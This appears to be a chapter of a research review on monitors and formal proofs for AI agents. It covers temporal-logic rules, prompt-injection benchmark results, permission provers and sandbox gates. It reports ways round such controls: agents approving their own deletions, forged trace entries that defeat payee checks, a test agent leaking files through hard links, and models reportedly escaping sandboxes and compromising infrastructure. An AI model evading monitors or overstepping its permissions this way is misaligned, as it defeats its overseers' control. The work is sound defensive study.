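MonPoly, the monitor used in the study, searches a log of timestamped events for cases that satisfy the negation of the rule, here a deletion of some x with no approval of x in the preceding 24 hours. It reports each such x and the time. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives an example similar to R2 (the daily cap on transfers), with a limit of $10,000 on each customer's withdrawals over 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports "12000, Alice" on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60,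 and MonPoly reports no violation because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart.

MonPoly accepts rules about the future only if they have a deadline, and it delays its verdict until the deadline has passed. It can therefore check R3 with a 24-hour limit, but not R3 as written, which has no deadline. Elkoussy and Perez check "eventually" rules only on finished runs, which they treat as complete.

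Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

- irreversible actions, such as deleting or cancelling
- switching off a protection, such as disabling or unlocking something
- moving money
- sending or sharing data
- changing a device or a setting.

A script turns tool calls into events by searching each tool's name for keywords. A name containing "delete" produces a "destructive" event, and one containing "confirm" produces an approval. Calls that only read data produce no event. For STAC, the script also drops the arguments and keeps only the chain number, so one approval, whatever it was for, covers every later risky action in that chain.

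Chain 395 is the run from the first section in which the agent's own `confirm_for_deletion` call counts as an approval. After translation, two events remain:

@309 approval(395)
@310 destructive(395)

The numbers after @ give only the order of events. MonPoly finds the approval before the deletion and raises no alarm. Chain 0 becomes a single event, @0 export(0), and MonPoly raises an alarm because the log contains no approval.

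Keywords are a crude way to classify actions. In an early version, the approval keyword "ack", meant for acknowledgements, also matched tool names containing "slack", such as `invite_user_to_slack`. The script counted 595 such calls as approvals, which suppressed later alarms. Correcting this raised detection in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The final version assigned 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools to the right type. Using the human labels instead would have raised detection across AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but also raised false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%. The reported false-alarm rate is therefore low partly because the script misclassified some tools.

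A developer can avoid this guesswork by declaring the possible events in advance. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs MonPoly inside two agent frameworks and allows agents to send only messages and tool calls with predefined, typed fields. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests on three applications, and enforcement added about 5% to the running time. The drawback is that agents can no longer write to each other in free text.

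### How many attacks the rules flagged

The monitor flagged the harmful final call in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). MonPoly, its formally verified counterpart VeriMon, an independent tool called DejaVu and the team's own program all flagged the same 347, so a bug in the monitor is unlikely. But all four relied on the same keyword translation, so their agreement does not test whether that translation is right.

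The AgentDojo results varied greatly by type of task:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

With only 123 harmless runs, the 95% interval for the overall false-alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. The problem is clearest in the banking figures, because attackers and users both want to move money. At the overall rates, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. The pattern extends beyond GPT-4o. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

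On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or leaked private information, which the order of calls doesn't reveal.

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, it came at the final harmful call, which a gate could still have blocked, and in 29.9% there was no alarm. For STAC, the figures were 11.8%, 61.5% and 26.7%. Some early alarms were probably coincidental, since the rules also fire on transfers and emails that belong to the user's own task.

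### Why the history was missing

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. Judging by tool names, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records contain one. No benchmark includes real times. In a run without approvals, the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo, so these results are not evidence that temporal logic improves detection.

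Better data extraction wouldn't help much. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so they cannot approve an action the agent proposes later. STAC's users write several messages. A search of those messages found language granting permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3 of them.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used in several of the live experiments. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything, and the customer writes about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave explicit permission before a change to the database, so approvals are common when the conversation allows them. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch. Kekatos and colleagues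 most want a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

The team also didn't test the time limits on real recordings. It wrote its own logs, and MonPoly correctly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. The results confirm that the operators work as intended, but not that such rules catch attacks.

### Following a payee through the trace

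The recordings do contain some useful history, such as who has been paid before. In two AgentDojo banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule that looks at the final call alone can't separate the two, but a rule that connects data across steps can:

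G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

With GPT-4o, this rule flagged 24% of the harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general rule on moving money. The share of successful attacks it flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients in the office tasks reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

The banking figure for harmless runs comes from only 25 GPT-4o runs, of which the old rule flagged 11 and the new rule 6, a drop of 20 percentage points. Across all models, the new rule removed false alarms in 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, a drop of about 11 points, or about half as large. Kekatos and colleagues report a very small p-value for this change, but it adds little to the size of the reduction, because the new rule only adds an exception to the old one and so could not have raised more alarms.

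Such a rule relies on the trace being genuine. An attacker who can insert text into the trace can make an unknown payee look known, and this defeated the check in almost all the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy is to tie each value to its source, so that an account number counts as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent actually made. This stopped every falsification the team tried, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup. On recordings without falsification, the two versions of the rule produced the same detections and false alarms in every run, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed that the original was unsafe.

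### What a log should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent logs record twelve fields for every event. For the office assistant, they would serve these purposes:

| Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|
| tool, action, object | what the assistant did, and to which file or account |
| recipient | who received money or data |
| timestamp | daily totals, deadlines and the expiry of approvals |
| actor, approval_id | who approved this particular action |
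| source, trust_domain | where a value came from and whether to trust it |
| session_id | whether a contact was already known before this run |
| state_before, state_after | what the action changed |

The benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. The software that runs the agent has all twelve fields when it makes a call, so recording them would add little overhead. R2 needs amounts, but the list has no field for them. An office would have to store amounts with the action or calculate them from the account balances before and after the action.

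Existing logging standards don't yet fill the gap. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for monitoring software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still has "Development" status, includes fields for the agent, the conversation and the model, but none for an approval. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that stores the approver's identity and the exact question that person saw, and links the entries cryptographically so that later changes are detectable. Recording each event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The system doesn't ensure that every event reaches the log.

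### Where data may end up

The assistant can put R4 (no personal data to unapproved recipients) at risk before it sends anything. Suppose it links the personnel folder to a folder that a contractor can read, so that new files are copied automatically. No file has been copied yet, but the next one added to the personnel folder will reach the contractor without another call by the assistant.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that catches this using a graph of storage locations, with an arrow wherever data can flow. An arrow has length 0 if it stays within a zone, such as the office's own servers, and length 1 if it crosses into another. Before each call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of the graph and checks whether a protected record could then reach a forbidden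 place. It would refuse the link between the two folders.

They prove that no single MFOTL formula can express this check for graphs of every size. Data may pass through any number of folders, but a fixed formula can follow only a limited number of steps. *SoK* (2026), a review of temporal rules in intrusion detection, also notes that standard MFOTL has no recursive definitions. They therefore use one monitor for locations, one for order and timing, and one for the meaning of text. The third searches for cue words, which is unreliable, so its alarms count only as "presumably violated". The combined verdict is the worst of the three.

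The main test simulated an assistant that plans medical evacuations and may share casualty records only with approved facilities. The team wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs. Each monitor alone missed seven attacks, and the best pair missed three. All three monitors together stopped eight attacks, and they stopped all nine when they also refused presumed violations. They blocked none of the harmless runs. In 400 randomly varied scenarios, they again missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. These results are weaker evidence than the replay study's lower figures, because the same team designed both the attacks and the rules and replayed no outside recordings.

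The team also looked for ways around its own monitors and found two flaws. Three tools could store a record without passing the location check, so complete mediation failed. The agent could also grant itself the authority a rule required, so the monitor now ignores any approval whose recorded actor is the agent. A monitor with the same condition would have raised an alarm on STAC chain 395.

### From replay to a working gate

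An office can run a gate's rules on its own logs before it switches the gate on. This shows how often each rule would fire, which known incidents it would catch and which fields the logs lack. The logs also show what would have happened with the gate on, but only up to the first alarm, because a block changes what the agent does next.

A gate with the five general rules would have left 87 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs unchanged. It would have refused an action in each of the other 36, and those runs might have failed or still succeeded. The gate could therefore have made at most 29.3% of the harmless runs fail.

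The limits for attacks are much wider. In 577 of the 6,680 attacked runs, the attack succeeded without raising an alarm, so it would also have succeeded behind the gate. Another 2,292 runs had at least one alarm, and how they would have ended after a block is unknown. The attack success rate behind the gate could therefore be anywhere from 8.6% to 42.9%, compared with 28.9% without it. The upper end is implausible because every interrupted run would have to end in a successful attack, but narrowing the range requires tests with a live agent.

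## Guarantees in deployed systems

In the second half of 2026, NVIDIA, AWS and Google released software that uses automated proof to check policies on what an agent may do. Such a proof can protect an organization only if a program enforces the policy as written and every effect the agent has passes through that program. Parts of the program can also be checked by proof, but whether anything bypasses it depends on how the organization has set up its accounts, networks and other software.

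### Comparing permissions with a solver

An agent that works for hours keeps running into refusals and asking for wider access, and a reviewer who grants such requests all day will eventually grant a bad one. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, includes a "policy prover" to help with this. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the method and traces it to earlier proofs about access policies for AWS's cloud servers and storage.

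The prover treats a policy as a formula P(x), which is true if the policy allows the action x. An action is a single request, described by features such as the program that sends it, the host that receives it, the method (GET to read, DELETE to delete) and the path of the object. To compare a new policy with an old one, the prover asks the solver Z3 for an x that satisfies

New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x).

Any such x is a request that the old policy forbade and the new one allows. If Z3 proves that none exists, the new policy allows no additional requests.

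Suppose the office assistant may delete files only in the folder /trash/. While tidying up the policy, someone drops the final slash, so the new version allows the assistant to delete any path that begins with "/trash". The query is then:

Is there an x such that host(x) = files, method(x) = DELETE, path(x) begins with "/trash", and path(x) does not begin with "/trash/"?

Z3 could return DELETE /trash-collection-contract.pdf, a case that a reviewer skimming the two versions would probably miss. If the new rule instead specifies the subfolder /trash/2026/, Z3 proves that no such x exists among the infinitely many possible file names, because every path in the subfolder also begins with "/trash/".

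NVIDIA (2026) describes checking a policy against a ceiling that the organisation defines, which replaces Old(x) in the formula. A proposal can be under the ceiling and still be too broad, for instance if the assistant needs one file but asks for the whole folder. A prototype for OpenShell therefore runs a second query against a narrower budget.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page states that the prover checks "modeled" permissions, and the prototype doesn't approve anything it can't model. If the ceiling allows everything except POST requests to /admin/, the prototype returns "unsupported" because its formulas don't yet represent exceptions. In April 2026, zredlined's *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap* still listed permissions for MCP tools as later work. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to services, so an office whose assistant uses it to reach the office's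 mail and bank should check whether the prover covers those calls.

The query covers a single request and has no record of earlier events, so it can't express R1 (no deletion without approval). An office could enforce much of R1 by changing the assistant's permissions over time. The assistant would start with no permission to delete, and each approval would let it delete one named file. The prover could then confirm that the change adds permission to delete that file and nothing else. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. That integration would suit this arrangement.

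NVIDIA also tested using an AI model to review the requests. In twelve sessions totalling nine hours, challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that the reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This supports having a second, deterministic check behind a fallible reviewer. It is weaker evidence for the prover, because ordinary validation might also have rejected a malformed policy. Twelve sessions without a breach are also compatible with a breach rate of up to 22% per session, if the sessions were alike.

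The same technique is spreading to other policy languages. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a Z3-based checker for its Common Expression Language. Google built it because an agent asked to write a policy may fit it to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on other inputs.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS previewed Greenlight at its re:Invent 2026 conference. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a customer uses it. The service denies all tools and network destinations by default, and the customer decides which to open. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded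 calls the change would have blocked. Like the replay described in the previous section, this check can't predict what an agent would do after the first blocked call.

Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* describes how Greenlight translates the rules into formulas and, like a model checker, looks for a counterexample among the combinations of tool calls that the agent could make. Finding none proves that the modelled system follows the rules, but only if the search covers every path in the model. The published accounts of Greenlight don't mention whether the search stops after a certain number of calls.

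Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, told Computertrends that the proof applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes a stronger claim from the keynote by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation or any way an agent can break a specified rule". The claim about breaking rules can be true if a sound gate checks every action, but the claim about misinterpretation is hard to accept when a language model translates English into rules, because it may mistranslate the English before any proof begins.

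Garman also argued that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The calculation is roughly right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 37%), but a gate prevents only errors that break a rule. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier €200 and the daily cap is €1,000, R2 doesn't stop the payment.

Whether a gate can enforce a rule can depend on how the rule is worded. Bice gives the example of an airline rule that an agent must never leave a passenger stranded. Read literally, this requires the agent to find another flight when one is cancelled. A gate can't make the agent do that, for the same reason it can't enforce R3. A gate can enforce a rule against cancelling a booking before the passenger has a confirmed replacement, which is the same type of rule as R1. However, this rule only covers cancellations made by the agent, so it doesn't protect passengers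 when the airline cancels a flight.

Greenlight sends approved policies either to the gateway of AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. AWS expresses the gateway's policies in Cedar, an open-source language designed for automated analysis, while Strands Box uses a rule engine called Dogwood. According to *Tether*, Cedar evaluates each call in isolation, while Dogwood adds temporal logic over the history of calls. R1 would therefore fit Dogwood better, unless other software looks up the approval and passes it to Cedar as an input. *Tether* also notes that Dogwood keeps no labels on files, so its rules can follow copied data only through a fixed number of steps. The comparison comes from researchers, mostly at Google, who built a rival system. They couldn't run Dogwood on their benchmarks because Strands Box supports only a restricted shell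 and limited Python.

There is no public evidence yet of how well any of this works in practice. AWS claims in its launch post, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks". The customers it names are at an earlier stage. Delta Air Lines "plans to use" the service, according to Help Net Security, and UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* lists Delta among companies that are considering it. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations are "working with" its platform. Neither AWS nor NVIDIA appears to have published how many agents run behind these gates, how often the gates block a call, or how often they block a harmless one.

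### Proofs about the checking program

A bug in a monitor can produce wrong verdicts even when the policy is correct. Such bugs are much less likely in the core of VeriMon, one of the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues ran on the STAC attacks. VeriMon's developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the monitoring algorithm reports exactly the violations of a formula in metric first-order temporal logic, and they generated the executable code from the verified definitions. When they compared its output with that of two unverified monitors, they found discrepancies that pointed to errors in those tools.

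The proof covers only what VeriMon does once it has a formula and a log of events. It doesn't cover the code that reads them in, the compiler, or the script that produced the events. VeriMon would have correctly processed the false approvals caused by the "slack" error in the replay study and raised no alarm.

*Tether* addresses how to determine what an action did, which is difficult when an agent can run shell commands. Suppose the agent uploads report.txt to an outside website, copies payroll.csv into report.txt, and uploads report.txt again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks salaries. A command that starts a script is even harder to judge, since its text may not reveal which files the script will open.

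Tether therefore runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command works on a temporary layer over the file system, and a proxy holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven types of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. It passes these actions to a policy written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

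The policy follows data by means of labels, which run from "public" to "secret". Every file has one, and so does the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read. In simplified form, with T for the context's label and max for the stricter of two labels:

- copying file s to file d sets label(d) to label(s)
- reading file r sets T to max(T, label(r))
- writing to file r sets label(r) to max(label(r), T).

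In the example, copying the payroll file makes report.txt sensitive, so the policy denies the second upload. It would still deny the upload after ten intermediate copies. It would also deny the upload of a paraphrase, because anything the model writes after reading the payroll file takes on that file's label. This is the strict treatment of model output described in the section on model checking, and it restricts the assistant in the same way.

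Different parts of Tether have very different support:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Rules for combining policies, such as that no added permission can override a required policy | proved in Lean |
| Seven properties of the benchmark policy, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context | proved in Lean for sequences of actions of any length |
| Translation of system calls into abstract actions | random testing (fuzzing) and attacks by an AI agent |
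| Operating system kernel, call tracing, temporary file layer, network proxy, Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | trusted |

Lean checks every step of the proofs of the seven properties, so the proofs are no weaker for having been written by a language model. For the fuzzing, the developers generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. For instance, they might copy a file with the ordinary copy command, a chain of three programs or a direct transfer inside the kernel.

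An AI agent tried, in ten tasks, to leak a protected file or alter a protected folder. It succeeded 40% of the time against the first version of Tether, partly because Tether didn't track hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, the rate fell to 0%. The Lean theorems would have been true of the first version too, because they describe abstract actions and the attacks exploited errors in the translation. A separate model discarded any command that used a channel Tether doesn't represent, so the 0% rate isn't evidence about attacks through those channels.

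For the main test, the developers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that asks a language model to judge commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
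| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose commands reveal little. But on LinuxArena alone, Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked only 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an office might well want to stop. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search through the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. If one run in 100 contained an attack, about 18% of the runs Tether blocked would contain one, compared with about 2% of the runs blocked by Kekatos and colleagues' general rules.

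These results probably overstate Tether's performance. The developers repeatedly refined the policy, using benchmark runs to find rules that needed improvement, so the false-alarm rate wasn't measured on fresh data. The 344 attacks also include only those in which Tether can trace every step. Among the other runs that the developers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required judging content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. Tether could intercept many of the rest only by forbidding background processes and databases. Coding agents can sometimes do without these, but an office assistant that works with customer records and accounts can't.

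### Complete mediation

All these proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every effect of the agent passes through the gate. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 report on computer security for the US Air Force. The report required a reference monitor that checks every access, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to analyse. Lean can help with the analysis, but whether the monitor checks every access is an empirical question about each installation, and the answer can change whenever someone adds an account, a network route or a plug-in.

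NVIDIA claims on its product page that with OpenShell "every action passes through policy enforcement". AWS claims only that its policies apply to all tool traffic routed through the gateway. If a developer gives the assistant a bank password and a direct connection to the bank, the transfers bypass the policy, but AWS's claim remains true.

A more awkward case is a deletion carried out by other software. Suppose the office's server runs a nightly clean-up job that deletes the files named in a list, and the assistant may edit that list. The assistant adds file B, and that night the job deletes it using its own permissions. The gate checked only an edit to a text file, yet the assistant has caused what R1 forbids. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary from September 2026, reports seven case studies of this general kind, in which coding agents escaped their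 sandboxes through trusted programs outside, and concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. It also describes an incident in which models escaped from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although those tests ran with reduced safeguards.

An engineer can make the condition more plausible by removing the agent's means of bypassing the gate. OpenShell's supervisor, which checks outgoing requests, runs outside the sandbox and holds the real passwords and access keys. It inserts them only after a request passes its checks, so a request that reached the bank by another route would lack a valid key. Kernel-level restrictions on files and networks also apply to code the agent writes and runs. NVIDIA's optional Sentry hardware watches the traffic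 from a separate processor and, according to the company, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Engineers still need to test these measures in the deployed system by attempting forbidden actions through every account and program the agent can influence. None of these measures would stop the nightly clean-up job, because it has its own valid key.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has used a similar arrangement for longer. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. The reachable sets discussed earlier determine when to switch. The safety argument covers the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and assumes nothing about the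 complex controller, which may be a neural network.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017, recommends this pattern under the name run-time assurance. The design places a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a function too complex to certify by ordinary means. Engineers must still show that the monitor's inputs are reliable and that each recovery function works from every state in which the switch may activate it.

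The deployed system with the best record is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which guards against human error. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system flies the manoeuvre. It has been in service since 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them, and people may do the same with a gate that blocks too many of an agent's harmless calls.

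There is much less experience with learned controllers. A neural network first flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research, in December 2022 as part of a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, including simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Its own safety systems can disengage the experimental controller when the aircraft exceeds set limits. Safety pilots were also on board to take over, though DARPA reported that they didn't have to during the dogfights. Twenty-one flights without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of up to 13% per flight, so the case for safety depended on the safety systems and the pilots.

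An office assistant's fallback is simpler than an aircraft's because it can usually do nothing, whereas an F-16 needs a manoeuvre that works at every speed and altitude. In other respects the aircraft is easier to protect. Its computer can measure altitude and speed, but the office assistant's gate has to detect whether a message contains personal data. A learned controller on the X-62A can move the control surfaces only through the flight computer, while an office assistant may have a dozen ways to delete a file.

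## Writing the specification, and the dispute over how far proof can reach

A proof about an agent starts from a rule written in a formal language, and if the rule is wrong, even a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues conclude in their systematic review that writing these rules is the field's bottleneck. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the review's headline figure suggests.

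For their review, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026 and found 89 records, 18 of them duplicates. One reviewer screened the other 71 by title and abstract, read 47 in full and kept 38. The team then rated nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine in which a rating drops one level for each weakness, such as narrow test conditions or reliance on a single study. Seven claims were rated "Very Low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The two rated "Moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

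Even these ratings are generous, because the review starts every claim at "High", while GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues advise stricter readers to lower each rating by one level, but "High" and "Low" are two levels apart. Lowering each rating by two levels would put all nine claims at "Very Low".

In September, three of the authors screened 37 records from a repeated search and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the repeated search found only 13 of the review's 38 studies, plus 11 relevant ones that the review lacks. All three also rejected three of the review's studies because these translate English into temporal logic without involving an agent. The review's findings on such translation are based largely on those three studies. The review also lists the "verifier tax" as evidence that enforcement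 lowers safe success, although safe success in that experiment was about as low with no verifier.

### Where the 24.8% comes from

The review's main evidence for the bottleneck is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations from English into a formal planning language have the right meaning. These figures come from a benchmark outside the 38 studies, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, first posted July 2024). *Planetarium* gave models a description of a starting situation and a goal, such as inverting each stack of blocks, to translate into PDDL, a language that planning programs read. All the tasks came from three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

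The scoring program converts each translation and its reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the description only implies, and tests whether the two graphs match. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% were correct. About seven in ten therefore looked usable but described the wrong problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2, an open model with 27 billion parameters, after training on the task.

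Neither figure measures how often a model would mistranslate R1 (no deletion without approval). Many of the errors came from models declaring types of objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this. The benchmark also tests planning problems rather than rules about trajectories, and the models it tested are more than two years old. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues cite accuracies of 44.4% to 86.11% for NL2Spec, a 2023 system, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

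A newer study reports much better results. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code write specifications for programs in the proof language Lean. They consider the specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own comparison with a reference specification. The true rate is probably between the two, because the comparison can reject a good specification that differs in form, and the looser judgement can accept a flawed one.

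The difference matters for long rule sets. If errors were independent and these rates carried over to agent rules, which nobody has shown, a 24-rule policy would be entirely correct 75% of the time at the higher rate and less than 1% of the time at the lower.

### An approval for the wrong file

Suppose the office asks a language model to formalise "No deletion without an approval". The office means that each deleted object needs its own approval:

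G ∀x (delete(x) → O approved(x)).

The model instead writes that some approval must have happened at some earlier point:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O ∃y approved(y)).

Both formulas are grammatical, and both are safety properties that a gate can enforce. A trace with three steps separates them:

| Step | Event | Intended R1 | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved(A) | not broken | not broken |
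| 2 | delete(A) | not broken | not broken |
| 3 | delete(B) | broken | not broken |

At step 3, the intended formula requires an approval of B, and there is none. The mistranslated formula requires only that something has been approved, so the approval of A satisfies it. A gate built from the mistranslation is sound and transparent in Ray's sense, and a proof assistant would accept the proof, but the AI assistant could still empty the archive after one approval.

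Ordinary tests may miss this mistake, because the two formulas give the same verdict when a test approves and deletes only one file. The first section's shortcut, which model checks a single file because R1 treats all files alike, would also hide it. Kekatos and colleagues' translation of the STAC attacks had the same gap, since it dropped the arguments and let one approval cover every later action in a chain.

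One remedy is to make the difference visible to someone who doesn't read logic. Given two candidate formulas, a solver can search for a trace that one permits and the other forbids, as NVIDIA's prover does with two policies. Here the shortest such trace is "approve A, delete B", and an office manager can decide whether to allow that. Dantas and colleagues list such comparisons among their research directions. The method only works if the candidates differ, however, and two drafts from the same model may contain the same error.

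### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

Once a rule is written, proving that a program obeys it takes much less work than it used to. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude prove security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such work used to take experts years.

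The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show that, from each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on the specified inputs, all under 64 MB. There are about 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below that size, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

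According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an independent program called Rocq checked the proofs, and Claude also repaired faulty code and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depended on the order of operations on open files, a small example of a fault in a trajectory. The guarantees hold for single-threaded programs on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most office computers have a different processor, so the proofs don't directly cover the library versions those computers run.

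*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the amount of proof in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. The difference hardly matters for trust, because Rocq checks every line and nobody has to read the proofs, though somebody still has to read the specification.

Anthropic and Theorem made the specification easy to write by choosing a rule that is nearly the same for every library. "Doesn't crash" requires no knowledge of what a library is for, and even a decoder that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it. R1, however, depends on what the office means by an approval, which no existing test defines.

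Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a separate Anthropic experiment that gives some idea of how useful the rule itself is. The experiment used 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that is often only implicit in its code. Claude Mythos 5 searched for them by writing informal correctness proofs and, separately, by reviewing the code.

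| Method | Bugs found, rule supplied | Bugs found, rule inferred from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Code review | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug broke and so told the model what to look for. A person writing rules in advance doesn't know which one will matter.

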